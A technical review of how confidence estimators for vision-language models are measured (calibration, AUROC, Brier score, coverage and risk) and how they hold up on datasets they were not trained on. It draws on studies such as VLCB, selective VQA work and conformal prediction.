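# Testing confidence estimators for vision-language models on data they were not trained on

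## What a confidence score is and how it is judged

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and generates text. It is often used for visual question answering, where it answers a question about an image. A confidence estimator is any method that gives each answer a score, usually between 0 and 1, meant to reflect how likely the answer is to be correct.

A confidence score matters when nobody has time to check every answer. Suppose a bank uses a model to read revenue figures off charts. The bank files answers with a confidence of 0.8 or more unchecked and sends the rest to an analyst. With this cutoff, it accepts that up to one in five of the unchecked figures may be wrong. A real bank would probably want a stricter cutoff. A hospital could do the same with scans, sending low-confidence answers to a radiologist.

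The bank cannot tell from average accuracy alone whether it will get that. *Confidence Estimation for Financial Vision-Language Models in Chart and Document Understanding* (Khanmohammadi, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that is right 80% of the time and gives every answer the same confidence. The analyst knows that about twenty answers in a hundred are wrong but not which ones, and so has to recheck all hundred. The paper's measurements come close to this. An estimator that asks the model for a percentage gave scores above 0.8 to between 87% and 94% of the wrong answers, depending on the test set. The bank's cutoff would have let nearly all of those errors through.

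### Where the score comes from

As the model processes an image and a question, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every position in the input. *Grounded or Guessing?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) tested five models whose hidden states hold between 2,560 and 5,376 numbers. The hidden state at the last position of the prompt is of particular interest because it sums up what the model has computed about the image and the question just before it writes its first word.

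A probe is a small classifier that reads hidden states and predicts whether the model's answer is correct. To build one, researchers freeze the vision-language model, so that its own weights never change, and run it on questions with known answers. They mark each generated answer as correct ($y=1$) or wrong ($y=0$) and train the classifier $f$ on the pairs of hidden state $h$ and label $y$. The confidence is then

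$$c = \sigma(f(h)),$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The training set in *Grounded or Guessing?* consists of 20,000 questions about everyday photographs, from a dataset named GQA. Even the largest probes in that comparison add only about 0.13% to the parameters of the smallest model.

Estimators are either trained probes or training-free scores. Probes need labelled answers and access to the model's internals, so they cannot be used on models that a company offers only through an online interface. Training-free scores come from the model's own outputs: the probabilities it assigns to its words, the average of those probabilities over several phrasings of the same question, or a percentage it writes on request. They need no labelled answers, but many require extra runs of the model for every question.

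Both families depend on a judgement of which answers are correct. In *Grounded or Guessing?*, another language model makes that judgement by comparing each answer with a reference answer. One author regraded 350 answers without seeing the model's verdicts and agreed with 98.3% of them, after excluding two answers that could not be clearly marked right or wrong. This agreement is reassuring, but it comes from a single grader and only 50 answers per dataset.

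Most of the evidence on how confidence estimators for vision-language models behave on unfamiliar data dates from 2026. A group around Reza Khanmohammadi and Mohammad Ghassemi at Michigan State University wrote many of the key studies. The evidence comes from models with up to about 27 billion parameters that are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their internals. The findings may not carry over to the much stronger closed models now on the market.

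### Calibration, ranking and the Brier score

A score is calibrated when its value matches the observed share of correct answers, so that about 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 are correct. The usual measure of departures from this is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the $n$ answers into bins $B_1, \dots, B_b$ by score, usually ten bins of equal width, and compare the mean score in each bin with the share of correct answers there:

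$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{j=1}^{b} \frac{|B_j|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{conf}(B_j) - \mathrm{acc}(B_j)\bigr|.$$

The best possible expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. One weakness of ECE is that scores that are too high and scores that are too low cancel out within a bin. The same cancelling happens when researchers pool several models' answers. For the same type of probe, Khanmohammadi and colleagues report an ECE of 0.071 when they average the ECEs of five models, and 0.056 when they pool all the answers first. Researchers also have to choose how to combine datasets. A pooled average computes a metric over all test items together, so large datasets dominate it, while an equal-weight average computes the metric for each dataset and then weights every dataset equally.

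Ranking concerns only the order of the scores. Draw one correct and one wrong answer at random. The AUROC is the probability that the correct answer has the higher score, with a tie counting as half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(C^{+} > C^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(C^{+} = C^{-}).$$

Here $C^{+}$ is the score of the correct answer and $C^{-}$ is the score of the wrong one. AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) explains that the curve plots the share of correct answers above each possible cutoff against the share of wrong answers above it, and that the area beneath the curve equals the probability just defined. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) leaves out the tie term. Taken literally, its formula gives an AUROC of 0 to a score that is the same for every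 answer, as if the score had put every pair in the wrong order.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so any rescaling that preserves the order leaves it unchanged, as *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) stresses. The same rescaling can greatly change the ECE.

The Brier score is the mean squared distance between the scores and the labels:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2.$$

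Lower values are better. It is a proper scoring rule, which *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) describes as one whose expected value is lowest when each confidence score equals the true probability of a correct answer. It therefore rewards both calibration and ranking but doesn't measure them separately.

The Brier score also depends on how easy the questions are. If a vision-language model answers a share $\pi$ of the questions correctly (its base accuracy), an estimator that gives every answer the score $\pi$ has a Brier score of $\pi(1-\pi)$. In *Grounded or Guessing?*, the base accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B ranges from 37.2% on college-level questions with ten options to 88.7% on yes/no questions about objects in photographs. The constant estimator would get a Brier score of 0.23 on the college questions and 0.10 on the photograph questions. Lower is better,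 yet the estimator can't separate correct answers from incorrect ones in either case. Brier scores are therefore suitable for comparing estimators on the same dataset, but can be misleading when used to compare one estimator across datasets.

### Threshold, coverage and risk

The bank's cutoff of 0.8 is a threshold, $\tau$, and its scheme is an instance of selective prediction, in which a system accepts some answers and withholds the others. Let $a_i = 1$ if $c_i \geq \tau$, and $a_i = 0$ otherwise. Coverage is the share of answers that the system accepts, and risk is the error rate among them:

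$$\mathrm{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i a_i, \qquad \mathrm{risk}(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i a_i\,(1-y_i)}{\sum_i a_i}.$$

Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually raises risk too. The error tolerance is the highest risk a user will allow, and the practical measure of an estimator is the largest coverage it can reach without exceeding that tolerance.

Keeping the error rate low can greatly reduce the share of questions a model answers. In *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022) applied these definitions to questions about images, with partial credit for answers that only a few human annotators had given. Their best models answered more than 70% of the questions in a standard dataset correctly. The same models could answer fewer than 7.5% of the questions when the error tolerance was 1% and the confidence score was the model's own output probability.

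If the score is calibrated, the threshold by itself limits the risk. Accepted answers are then correct at a rate equal to their mean score, which is at least $\tau$. With $\tau = 0.8$, their long-run error rate is at most 20%.

### Two scores for the same ten answers

A confidence score can be perfect on calibration or ranking and still do badly on the other. Suppose a model gives ten answers, six correct and four wrong. Score A gives 0.98 to each correct answer and 0.92 to each wrong one, so it ranks them perfectly but is poorly calibrated. Score B gives 0.60 to all ten, which matches the model's accuracy but doesn't separate correct answers from wrong ones.

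| | Score A | Score B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| ECE, ten bins | 0.356 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.339 | 0.240 |
| Coverage at threshold 0.8 | 100% | 0% |
| Risk at threshold 0.8 | 40% | none accepted |

The 6 correct and 4 wrong answers form 24 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Score A is higher for the correct answer in every pair, while Score B is the same for both answers. Under Score A, every answer falls into the top bin, where the mean score is 0.956 and the accuracy is 0.6, so the ECE is 0.356. Under Score B, the only occupied bin has a mean score of 0.6 and an accuracy of 0.6, so the ECE is 0.

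Neither score is useful at the bank's threshold. Using Score A means filing all four errors, and using Score B means sending everything to the analyst. But Score A is easy to fix, because a few labelled answers would be enough to show that a threshold of 0.95 accepts the six correct answers and none of the wrong ones. No threshold fixes Score B, since any threshold accepts either everything or nothing. Score B still has the better ECE and Brier score.

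Researchers disagree about whether users should care more about ranking or calibration. Khanmohammadi and colleagues, in the finance study, hold that only calibration supports handing cases over to a person, and that a score with perfect ranking and poor calibration "yields no safe operating point". That claim is too strong, because Score A has a safe operating point at 0.95, though the user has no way to find it without labels. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, lean the other way and note that measures of selective prediction generally depend only on relative confidence. Whitehead and colleagues left out temperature scaling, a popular recalibration method, because it does not change the order of the answers and so cannot change the trade-off between risk and coverage.

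Much of the conflict goes away once we know how the user picks the threshold. A user with labelled answers from the data at hand can tune the threshold, and with enough of them can bound the error rate statistically. This user needs the score to rank answers well. A user who fixes the threshold at 0.8 in advance and never checks it needs calibration for the error rate to hold, and still needs good ranking for the scheme to save any work.

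### When the data change

Each of these numbers describes a score on a particular dataset. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, points out that calibration is defined relative to a distribution. In his example, a pandemic makes one illness far more common, so a lung X-ray classifier whose probabilities fitted earlier patients needs adjusting for new ones. Kamath and colleagues measured how calibration differed between datasets for a model that answers questions about text. At an output probability of 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on new questions from its training dataset, but only about 45% on questions from other datasets.

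An in-distribution test uses new items from the dataset the probe was trained on, while an out-of-domain test uses a dataset not used in training. The data can shift between the two in three ways, which differ in how they affect the hidden states $h$ and the correctness labels $y$.

| What changes | What stays fixed | Calibration | Ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The inputs, $P(h)$ (covariate shift) | $P(y \mid h)$ | survives if the score is exact for every hidden state | can rise or fall |
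| The base accuracy, $P(y)$ (label shift) | $P(h \mid y)$ | breaks | unchanged |
| The relation between hidden state and correctness, $P(y \mid h)$ (concept shift) | nothing one can rely on | unpredictable | unpredictable |

**The inputs change.** Suppose half the answers in one dataset have a 90% chance of being correct and half have a 10% chance, while in another dataset the chances are 60% and 40%. A score that states each chance exactly is perfectly calibrated on both. Its AUROC is 0.90 on the first dataset but 0.60 on the second, because the answers there are harder to tell apart, not because the probe has a defect that better training could fix. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) proves the general result for medical prediction models: a perfectly calibrated model stays calibrated when the inputs change, but its AUROC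 may change.

The proof requires more than a low ECE. The score must equal the true chance for every hidden state, and the new data may contain only kinds of hidden states that also appear in the old data. Score B, a constant 0.60, shows why the first condition matters. It is calibrated on a dataset with 60% base accuracy, but on a harder mix of questions the accuracy would fall while the score stayed at 0.60. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) makes a similar point with a synthetic example in which calibrating an imperfect classifier on the old data gives a different result from calibrating it on the new data. The second condition is doubtful when a probe trained on photographs is applied to financial charts, which may well produce hidden states that no photograph did.

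**The base accuracy changes.** Here correct answers look just as they did before, and so do wrong ones, but the proportions differ. The AUROC compares correct answers with wrong ones and takes no account of how many there are of each, so it stays put. Calibration does not. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) shows that even the best possible classifier, calibrated on the old data, needs a correction. The correction follows from Bayes' rule. If base accuracy moves from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, an answer with the calibrated score $c$ has a new chance $c'$ of being correct, given by

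$$\frac{c'}{1-c'} = \frac{c}{1-c} \cdot \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

Qwen3-VL-8B's base accuracies illustrate the size of this effect. The model answers 69.0% of the GQA test questions correctly. If the datasets differed only in base accuracy, a score of 0.8 calibrated on GQA would correspond to a 93% chance of being correct on the yes/no questions about objects and a 52% chance on the ten-option college questions. A bank or hospital that kept its threshold at 0.8 would be needlessly cautious on the yes/no questions and would accept answers that are too likely to be wrong on the college questions.

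**The relation changes.** A pattern in the hidden state that occurs with correct answers about photographs might occur with misread axes on charts. Then neither property is guaranteed to hold, and the AUROC can even drop below 0.5, meaning wrong answers tend to score higher than correct ones. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls this the hardest type of shift, since no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in how inputs and labels relate. $P(y \mid h)$ also changes under label shift, but there knowing the new base accuracy is enough to correct for it.

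A fall in base accuracy is not enough to show which of the three has happened. The new questions may include more of the hard kinds that the probe already scores correctly, in which case calibration can hold. Nor is it safe to rely on van Amsterdam's theory that calibration should be the stable property whenever the inputs cause the outcome. The hidden state at the end of the prompt comes before the answer and helps to produce it, but whether the answer is correct also depends on what the image shows, which the hidden state may not capture. Van Amsterdam warns that calibration can fail when variables outside the model shift as well. The empirical support for the theory is also thin. Across 1,170 validation studies of heart-disease models, the AUROC varied more for the kind of model where the theory predicts it would, but only 16 of those studies concerned the other kind.

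In real use, a system often sees several kinds of data together, and this can make a confidence score rank answers less well. Suppose a score gives 0.5 to correct and 0.3 to wrong answers about photographs, and 0.9 to correct and 0.7 to wrong answers about charts. It ranks answers perfectly within each group, but in an even mixture the wrong chart answers outrank the correct photograph answers, and the AUROC falls to 0.75. Kamath and colleagues saw this effect in their text model, whose overconfidence on unfamiliar questions was harmful mainly when those questions were mixed with familiar ones.

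According to *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025), a different AUROC on the new data rules out a pure change in base accuracy. Van Amsterdam argues that when calibration and AUROC both hold steady, the two settings were probably never very different. A uniformly good result would then be weaker evidence of robustness than it looks, although a footnote in the same paper constructs an exception. Both inferences require labelled answers from the new data, which a user deciding whether to trust a score often lacks. Such a user has to decide what a good result on somebody else's dataset implies for the data at hand.

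## The view that testing within one dataset is enough

Many researchers never face this problem, because they report only in-distribution tests.

The main argument for testing within one dataset is that changing the dataset changes many things at once. Moving a probe from photographs to charts, for example, also changes the base accuracy, the kinds of question and the form of the answers. If the questions and the vision-language model stay fixed, a difference between two estimators can only come from the estimators themselves or from chance.

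In 2022, Whitehead and colleagues trained and tested a probe within VQA v2, a large dataset of questions about everyday photographs, using models that are small and weak by current standards. They trained four models on the official training set, then divided the 214,000 validation questions into 40% for training the probe, 10% for tuning it and 50% for the final test, with no image in more than one part. The probe, which they call a selector, takes the model's representations of the image, the question and the answer, and predicts how much credit the answer deserves. With CLIP-ViL, the most accurate of the four models, and an error tolerance of 1%, the model's own output probability covered 6.8% of the questions and the selector covered 15.7%. A perfect selector would have covered 65.7%. At a tolerance of 20%, the selector had almost no advantage, with the two methods covering 82.3% and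 82.7%.

Because everything else stayed the same, they could also find out where the gain came from. A selector given only the image or only the question covered almost none of the tuning questions at the 1% tolerance, while one given everything covered 12.9%. Training the selector to predict partial credit, rather than just right or wrong, roughly doubled its coverage. Differences this small would be hard to detect if each selector had been tested on different questions.

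A shared test also lets later researchers measure progress. Dancette, Whitehead and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers*, reused the same test questions and raised the best coverage at 1% risk from 15.8% to 32.9%. Their new method trains ten copies of the model, each on nine tenths of the data. Each copy answers the tenth it has not seen, and the selector learns from which of those answers were correct. Most of the improvement came from using a better model, which is clear only because both groups used the same test questions. The newer model, OFA-Large, reached 30.9% with the old method, which accounts for about 15 of the 17 points gained, whereas the new method raised CLIP-ViL's coverage only to 18.4%.

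### Thresholds and guarantees

Theory also supports in-distribution tests. A threshold that keeps the error rate at 5% on one random half of a dataset should keep it near 5% on the other half, and in practice it does. Whitehead and colleagues set thresholds on their tuning questions for target risks of 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%, and the risk on the test questions was within 0.26 percentage points of each target. This error is small at the higher targets, but at the 1% target the actual risk was 1.22%, so users would have seen about a fifth more errors than the target allowed.

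Conformal prediction turns this regularity into a formal guarantee. It usually produces a set of possible answers rather than a confidence score, and the guarantee is that the set $C$ contains the correct answer with at least a chosen probability:

$$P(\text{correct answer} \in C) \geq 1 - \alpha.$$

*The Art of Saying "Maybe"* (Azad, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) applied conformal prediction to 18 vision-language models and six multiple-choice datasets, with a target error rate of $\alpha = 0.1$. For each question with a known answer, the simplest of its three variants computes a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct option. It then finds the value $\hat{q}$ that about 90% of these scores do not exceed. For a new question, it scores every option the same way and returns the set of options that score at most $\hat{q}$. If the new question comes from the same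 source as the old ones, the score of its correct option is equally likely to have any rank among theirs, so the set includes that option about 90% of the time.

Azad and colleagues split each dataset in half, computed $\hat{q}$ on one half as calibration and tested on the other. The prediction sets contained the correct answer at the guaranteed rate in most cases, with minor shortfalls on harder datasets such as MMMU-Pro, which has college-level questions with up to ten options. These shortfalls are consistent with the theory, because the guarantee is an average over random splits, and with about 1,200 questions in MMMU-Pro, chance can easily move the observed rate by a point or two.

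The same experiment also suggests that the guarantee would not carry over to another dataset. InternVL3-8B's sets held an average of 1.0 options on ScienceQA, a collection of school science questions, and 6.8 on MMMU-Pro. The model answers 90.4% of ScienceQA questions correctly and 30.6% of MMMU-Pro questions. If someone applied the ScienceQA threshold to MMMU-Pro and the sets still held one option, they would contain the correct answer about 31% of the time, not 90%. The guarantee requires the calibration and test questions to be interchangeable. Random splitting ensures this within one dataset, but there is no equivalent step for two different datasets.

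### What a probe learns from its own dataset

In-distribution testing has remained common with larger models. In *HARMONY*, Mushtaq, Fabian and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer to score answers from the question, the answer, the probability of each word and the model's hidden states. They used two datasets, OK-VQA and A-OKVQA, whose questions require common sense or outside knowledge as well as the image. For each dataset, they trained a separate scorer on the training questions and tested it on the official validation questions. On A-OKVQA, with the model LLaVA-7B, their scorer had an AUROC of 0.840, against 0.787 for a selector of the earlier type. Coverage at 10% risk rose from 43.8% to 60.6%.

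These figures support the claim that one trained scorer is better than another. They are weaker evidence that trained scorers beat training-free ones, because the trained scorers were trained on thousands of labelled answers from the dataset used in the test, while the training-free scores used none. In a longer version of the paper, Mushtaq and colleagues found that their scorer needed at least 2,000 labelled answers on A-OKVQA to match the model's average word probability, a training-free score, and about 6,000 to overtake the best existing methods.

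The longer version also includes PathVQA, a dataset of questions about medical images, on which the scorer reached an AUROC of 0.973 and the average word probability reached 0.824. The scorer's figure is so high that it may partly have learned which kinds of PathVQA question the model tends to get wrong, which would help on more PathVQA questions but perhaps not on other datasets. Mushtaq and colleagues tested a simple version of this possibility on A-OKVQA by giving the scorer only the text of the question and answer. Its AUROC dropped to 0.594, so the wording alone explains little of its performance on that dataset. The same check would be more useful on PathVQA, where the scores are most surprising.

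They also ran a small test on unfamiliar data, training the scorer on A-OKVQA and testing it on mixtures with a growing share of OK-VQA questions. The AUROC fell steadily for every trained scorer, though theirs stayed ahead. It also fell for the average word probability, which requires no training. Part of the decline is probably because OK-VQA questions are harder to score. Even a scorer trained on OK-VQA reached only 0.796 there with the same model, compared with 0.837 on A-OKVQA. The two datasets are also similar, so this is a mild test.

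### Mixing familiar and unfamiliar questions

Kamath and colleagues had already run a harder test in 2020, on questions about text. They trained a model on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on 4,000 new SQuAD questions mixed with 4,000 from one of five other datasets. Those datasets drew on sources such as news articles and trivia. The model answered about 81% of the SQuAD questions correctly but only 18% to 48% of the others, depending on the dataset. A good estimator therefore had to reject many of the unfamiliar questions, but not all of them.

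They compared the model's output probability with what they call a calibrator, a random forest that predicts whether an answer is correct. It uses only seven features: the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the model's five highest output probabilities. One version was trained on SQuAD alone, and another on equal numbers of questions from SQuAD and a second dataset, which was always different from the unfamiliar dataset in the test. The results are averages over all 20 ways of choosing the second dataset and the unfamiliar one.

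| Confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and a second dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect selection | 74.9% | 66.6% |

An in-distribution test would have missed most of this, since the calibrator's advantage appeared only in mixtures of datasets. Some of that advantage seems to come from recognising which dataset a question came from. Passage lengths differ greatly between the datasets, and without passage length as a feature, the better calibrator's coverage at 80% accuracy fell from 56.1% to 51.7%. Length is a legitimate clue, but it may not help with an unfamiliar dataset whose passages are similar in length to SQuAD's.

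Dancette and colleagues applied the mixed test to questions about images, taking familiar questions from VQA v2 and unfamiliar ones from AdVQA, whose questions were written by people trying to make models trained on VQA v2 fail. Both datasets use photographs from the same collection, so only the questions are unusual. With 10% AdVQA questions in the mixture, the best coverage at 1% risk fell from 32.9% to 25.4%. When the same model's output probability was used as the confidence estimate, coverage fell from 16.3% to 1.3%.

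Some loss of coverage is inevitable when the questions get harder. A hypothetical selector that refused every AdVQA question and treated VQA v2 questions as before would have a coverage equal to its VQA v2 coverage multiplied by the share of VQA v2 questions in the mix. The table compares this selector with the measured results for OFA-Large at 5% risk, where a few errors affect the figures less than they do at 1%.

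| Share of AdVQA questions | Output probability | Learned selector | Selector that refuses all AdVQA questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 53.8% | 59.4% | 59.4% |
| 10% | 43.7% | 51.1% | 53.5% |
| 33% | 21.0% | 30.9% | 39.6% |
| 50% | 6.2% | 19.7% | 29.7% |
| 67% | 0.5% | 10.3% | 19.8% |

The learned selector did worse than blanket refusal in every mixture, even though the model answers nearly half of the AdVQA questions correctly. This happens because some wrong answers to AdVQA questions score as high as the best answers to ordinary ones, so the threshold has to be raised for all questions.

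All these coverage figures are also optimistic because they use the best threshold for each mixture, chosen using the test answers. A real user would have to choose the threshold beforehand. Dancette and colleagues tried this by setting thresholds on VQA v2 questions alone.

| Target risk | Actual risk, VQA v2 only | Actual risk, 10% AdVQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.99% | 1.47% |
| 5% | 4.99% | 6.29% |
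| 10% | 10.05% | 11.99% |

The overall risk was 6.29% instead of 5%, and the extra errors were concentrated in the unfamiliar questions. These risks and the matching coverage figures imply that the system accepted a little over a quarter of the AdVQA answers, and that about 30% of those were wrong. For someone who mostly asked unusual questions, the system would have been far less reliable than the average suggests.

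Adding questions from two other unfamiliar datasets to the selector's training data, a remedy that worked for text, did not work here. For the smaller model, OFA-Base, coverage at 1% risk in the 10% mixture fell slightly, from 19.0% to 18.5%. Features designed to detect unusual inputs also made little difference.

AdVQA is close to a worst case, since its questions were meant to fool models. Dancette and colleagues found a milder effect with VizWiz, a dataset of photographs and questions from blind and visually impaired people. When half of the questions came from VizWiz, OFA-Base with a selector covered 9.3% of the mixture at 1% risk, compared with 3.2% when half came from AdVQA. Yet the model's accuracy was lower on the VizWiz mixture, at 48% against 59%. The VizWiz images look different from ordinary photographs, which probably makes them easier to recognise and refuse. The drop in accuracy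 is therefore a poor predictor of how much worse a confidence score will perform.

The mixtures also weaken the argument from comparability. On VQA v2 alone, the new training method gave OFA-Large a coverage of 59.4% at 5% risk, compared with 58.1% for the older method. When two thirds of the questions came from AdVQA, the older method had the higher coverage, 11.2% compared with 10.3%. These gaps are small, and the new method still did better in the 10% mixture. But a user choosing an estimator for unfamiliar data can't assume that the one that did best on the original dataset will also do best there.

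### When the tested data are the deployed data

A defender of in-distribution testing can accept all of these results. The thresholds failed because the test questions came from a different source than the calibration questions, a case that in-distribution testing doesn't cover. If the deployment data come from the same source as the test data, the method is sound, as the near-perfect match on VQA v2 shows.

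The reply is correct, and its condition is realistic for some users. Suppose the bank reads the same types of chart from the same publishers every quarter. It can draw a random sample of its charts, check the model's answers by hand, train or tune an estimator on one part of the sample and test it on the rest. The result should hold as long as the charts, the model and the prompt stay the same. Such a user may also have better options than a probe. When Kamath and colleagues used labelled questions from the unfamiliar dataset, they got better results by training the question-answering model on them and using its output probability than by training a calibrator.

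A published result on VQA v2 or A-OKVQA doesn't meet the condition for the bank, however carefully the researchers split the data. It can still help the bank decide which estimators to try first. The bank's own test can go out of date, for example when a publisher redesigns its charts or staff start asking new kinds of questions.

How much change the bank can afford depends on its tolerance. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the accepted answers comes from unfamiliar material with an error rate $r_u$, and the rest has the expected error rate $r_0$, the overall risk is

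$$r = (1-\varepsilon)\,r_0 + \varepsilon\,r_u.$$

Suppose $r_u = 30\%$, about the error rate for the accepted AdVQA answers at the 5% target. If a bank expects 10% errors, its error rate would double only when half of the accepted answers came from unfamiliar charts. If it expects 1% errors, the rate would double when about one accepted answer in thirty came from unfamiliar charts.

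## The view that probes should be tested on domains they never saw

Not every user can label a sample of their own data. A firm that sells one confidence estimator to many hospitals has to rely on a probe trained on other material, and in-distribution results are weak evidence of how well it will work at the next hospital. In *Grounded or Guessing?*, Khanmohammadi and colleagues argue that an estimator that succeeds only on its training distribution "offers no deployment guarantee". In May 2026 they released a benchmark based on this argument, the Vision-Language Model Confidence Estimation Benchmark (VLCB). Its probes are trained only on GQA, the dataset of questions about everyday photographs, and then score answers about medical images, financial charts, college exam questions and open dialogue.

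A second reason to test on unseen domains is that a probe may partly just recognise the kinds of question its model gets wrong, a possibility raised by the very high PathVQA score. The VLCB training sample covers 104 types of GQA question, such as where an object is or how two objects relate. Recognising which of these types the model gets wrong should help little on a financial chart, so good results on charts would be evidence that the probe has learned something more general.

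### How the benchmark works

The probes train on 20,000 GQA questions, and the researchers use 5,000 more to choose settings and decide when to stop training. They keep the version with the highest value of

$$0.6 \cdot \mathrm{AUROC} + 0.4 \cdot (1 - \mathrm{ECE})$$

on those 5,000 questions. No labelled answer from another dataset affects the training or this choice. The test set has 30,514 items.

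| Test set | Items | Images | Mean question length, words | Reference answer | Base accuracy of the five models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GQA | 12,568 | everyday photographs | 8.5 | usually one word | 54–70% |
| POPE | 9,000 | everyday photographs | 7.2 | yes or no | 84–89% |
| GMAI-MMBench | 4,549 | medical images | 30.3 | one of up to five options | 35–60% |
| MMMU-Pro, 4 options | 1,720 | college course material | 54.1 | one of four options | 18–48% |
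| MMMU-Pro, 10 options | 1,725 | college course material | 77.8 | one of ten options | 11–37% |
| MME-Finance | 892 | financial charts and tables | 11.3 | free text | 22–52% |
| LLaVA-in-the-Wild | 60 | mixed | 11.2 | one or more sentences | 25–52% |

A typical GQA question asks whether a brown horse is to the left or right of a person standing on the road, and the answer is "left". POPE tests for object hallucination, where a model describes things that are not in the picture. One of its questions asks whether there is a spoon in the image, and the answer is no. POPE's images are of the same kind as GQA's and its questions are slightly shorter, but every answer is yes or no.

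The questions in the next two datasets are different in almost every way. A GMAI-MMBench question shows an MRI scan with a marked area and asks whether it is the heart, gallbladder, stomach, liver or necrotic tissue. The expected answer is a letter. MMMU-Pro covers 30 college subjects. One of its questions shows a potato leaf with brown patches and lists ten possible causes, from overwatering to a viral infection. The correct answer is mite feeding. With the options included, the average ten-option question is about nine times as long as a GQA question.

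MME-Finance also has short questions, but its images are candlestick charts, line charts and tables, some of them photographed or captured on a phone. In one example, the model must identify which company a chart represents and where it is listed, and the answer is Microsoft Corporation, NASDAQ. LLaVA-in-the-Wild has the most open-ended answers. When asked whether a fridge contains strawberry-flavoured yogurt, the model should say no, and the reference answer also describes the yogurts that are there.

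Five open-weight models answer all these questions. DeepSeek-VL2 is the smallest, using 4.5 billion parameters at a time, and Gemma-3-27B is the largest, with 27 billion. Between them are Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-NeXT-13B and InternVL3.5-14B. The models differ in both their image encoders and their language models, so a result that holds for all five probably doesn't depend on a quirk of one design. Each model is instructed to answer briefly and completely. The model always picks the most probable next token (greedy decoding), and answers are limited to 64 tokens, or roughly 50 words.

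The token limit probably affects which answers count as correct. DeepSeek-VL2 gets 18.4% of the four-option MMMU-Pro questions right, while random guessing would get 25%. Its answers to these questions average about 30 words, compared with 5 for Qwen3-VL-8B, so many of them probably reached the limit before naming an option. For this model, a probe would partly be predicting whether the answer will finish within the limit, and the correct prediction could change if a user raised it.

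### Who decides what is correct

OpenAI's language model gpt-5-mini grades all the answers, and it receives the image as well as the text. Khanmohammadi and colleagues use it even for multiple-choice questions, where comparing letters might be enough, because grading datasets by different rules could create false differences between them.

The human and the judge agreed on 98.3% of the 350 answers checked, but agreement looks weaker on finance than on the other sets. Three of the six disagreements were about financial charts, and in all three the judge had rejected an answer that the human accepted. That is about one in eight of the 25 rejected finance answers in the check. If the same rate held throughout the finance set, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy there would be about 58% rather than the recorded 52%. Three cases are too few to rely on, but they are a reason for caution about small calibration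 differences on this set. The check also did not test the reference answers, which for the dialogue questions came from another language model, GPT-4.

The researchers also checked for leakage, meaning test items that the probe had already seen in training. They compared question text and image fingerprints in the GQA training and validation data with those in each of the seven test sets, and found no matching pairs. When they compared images alone, they found five training photographs that also appear in POPE, with different questions. The comparison of text and images together rules out copied items as an explanation for a probe's success, but it can't show whether the vision-language models saw some of the test questions in their own, much larger training data.

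### How far each test set is from the training data

A test set can share no items with the training data and still be very similar to it. The seven test sets vary a lot in how similar they are to the training data.

**GQA** is the in-distribution reference and makes up 41% of the test items. The match is imperfect, since all five models do worse on the GQA test questions than on the training questions, by 6 points for Gemma-3-27B to 11 points for DeepSeek-VL2. On the validation questions, they stay within about 2 points of their training accuracy. One possible reason is that the test questions cover only 398 images, with about 32 questions per image, and these images may happen to be hard. Another is that some of the models saw GQA's training and validation questions during their training.

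Whatever the reason, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy falls from 77.5% on the training questions to 69.0% on the test questions, which is enough to matter for calibration. If nothing else changed, a score of 0.8 calibrated on the training questions would correspond to a 72% chance of being correct on the test questions. Some of the calibration error on the in-distribution test set may therefore come from a change in the data.

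The probe wasn't trained on POPE, but POPE is hardly a new domain, because its photographs come from a pool that overlaps with GQA's. The main difference is that its questions are easier, with base accuracies 17 to 30 points higher than on GQA. POPE is therefore useful for testing whether a score stays calibrated when questions get easier, but it can't show that a probe works on unfamiliar images.

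GQA and POPE together account for 71% of the test items, so a pooled average mostly reflects performance on everyday photographs. The average can also be raised by a score that only identifies which dataset an item came from. Suppose a score gave each of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers the model's overall accuracy on that dataset, such as 0.887 for POPE and 0.690 for GQA. Its pooled AUROC, calculated from the published counts, would be 0.70, even though it is no better than chance within any dataset. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also report equal-weight averages, which remove this advantage.

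GMAI-MMBench is a much harder test of transfer, and its 4,549 items are enough for fairly precise results. But the images, question length, answer format and difficulty all change at once, so if a probe does badly, we can't tell from the benchmark which change was responsible.

MMMU-Pro comes closest to a controlled comparison because its two versions use nearly the same questions with different numbers of options. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy falls from 47.1% with four options to 37.2% with ten. Good results on both versions count as one test of a probe on college-level questions, not two independent tests.

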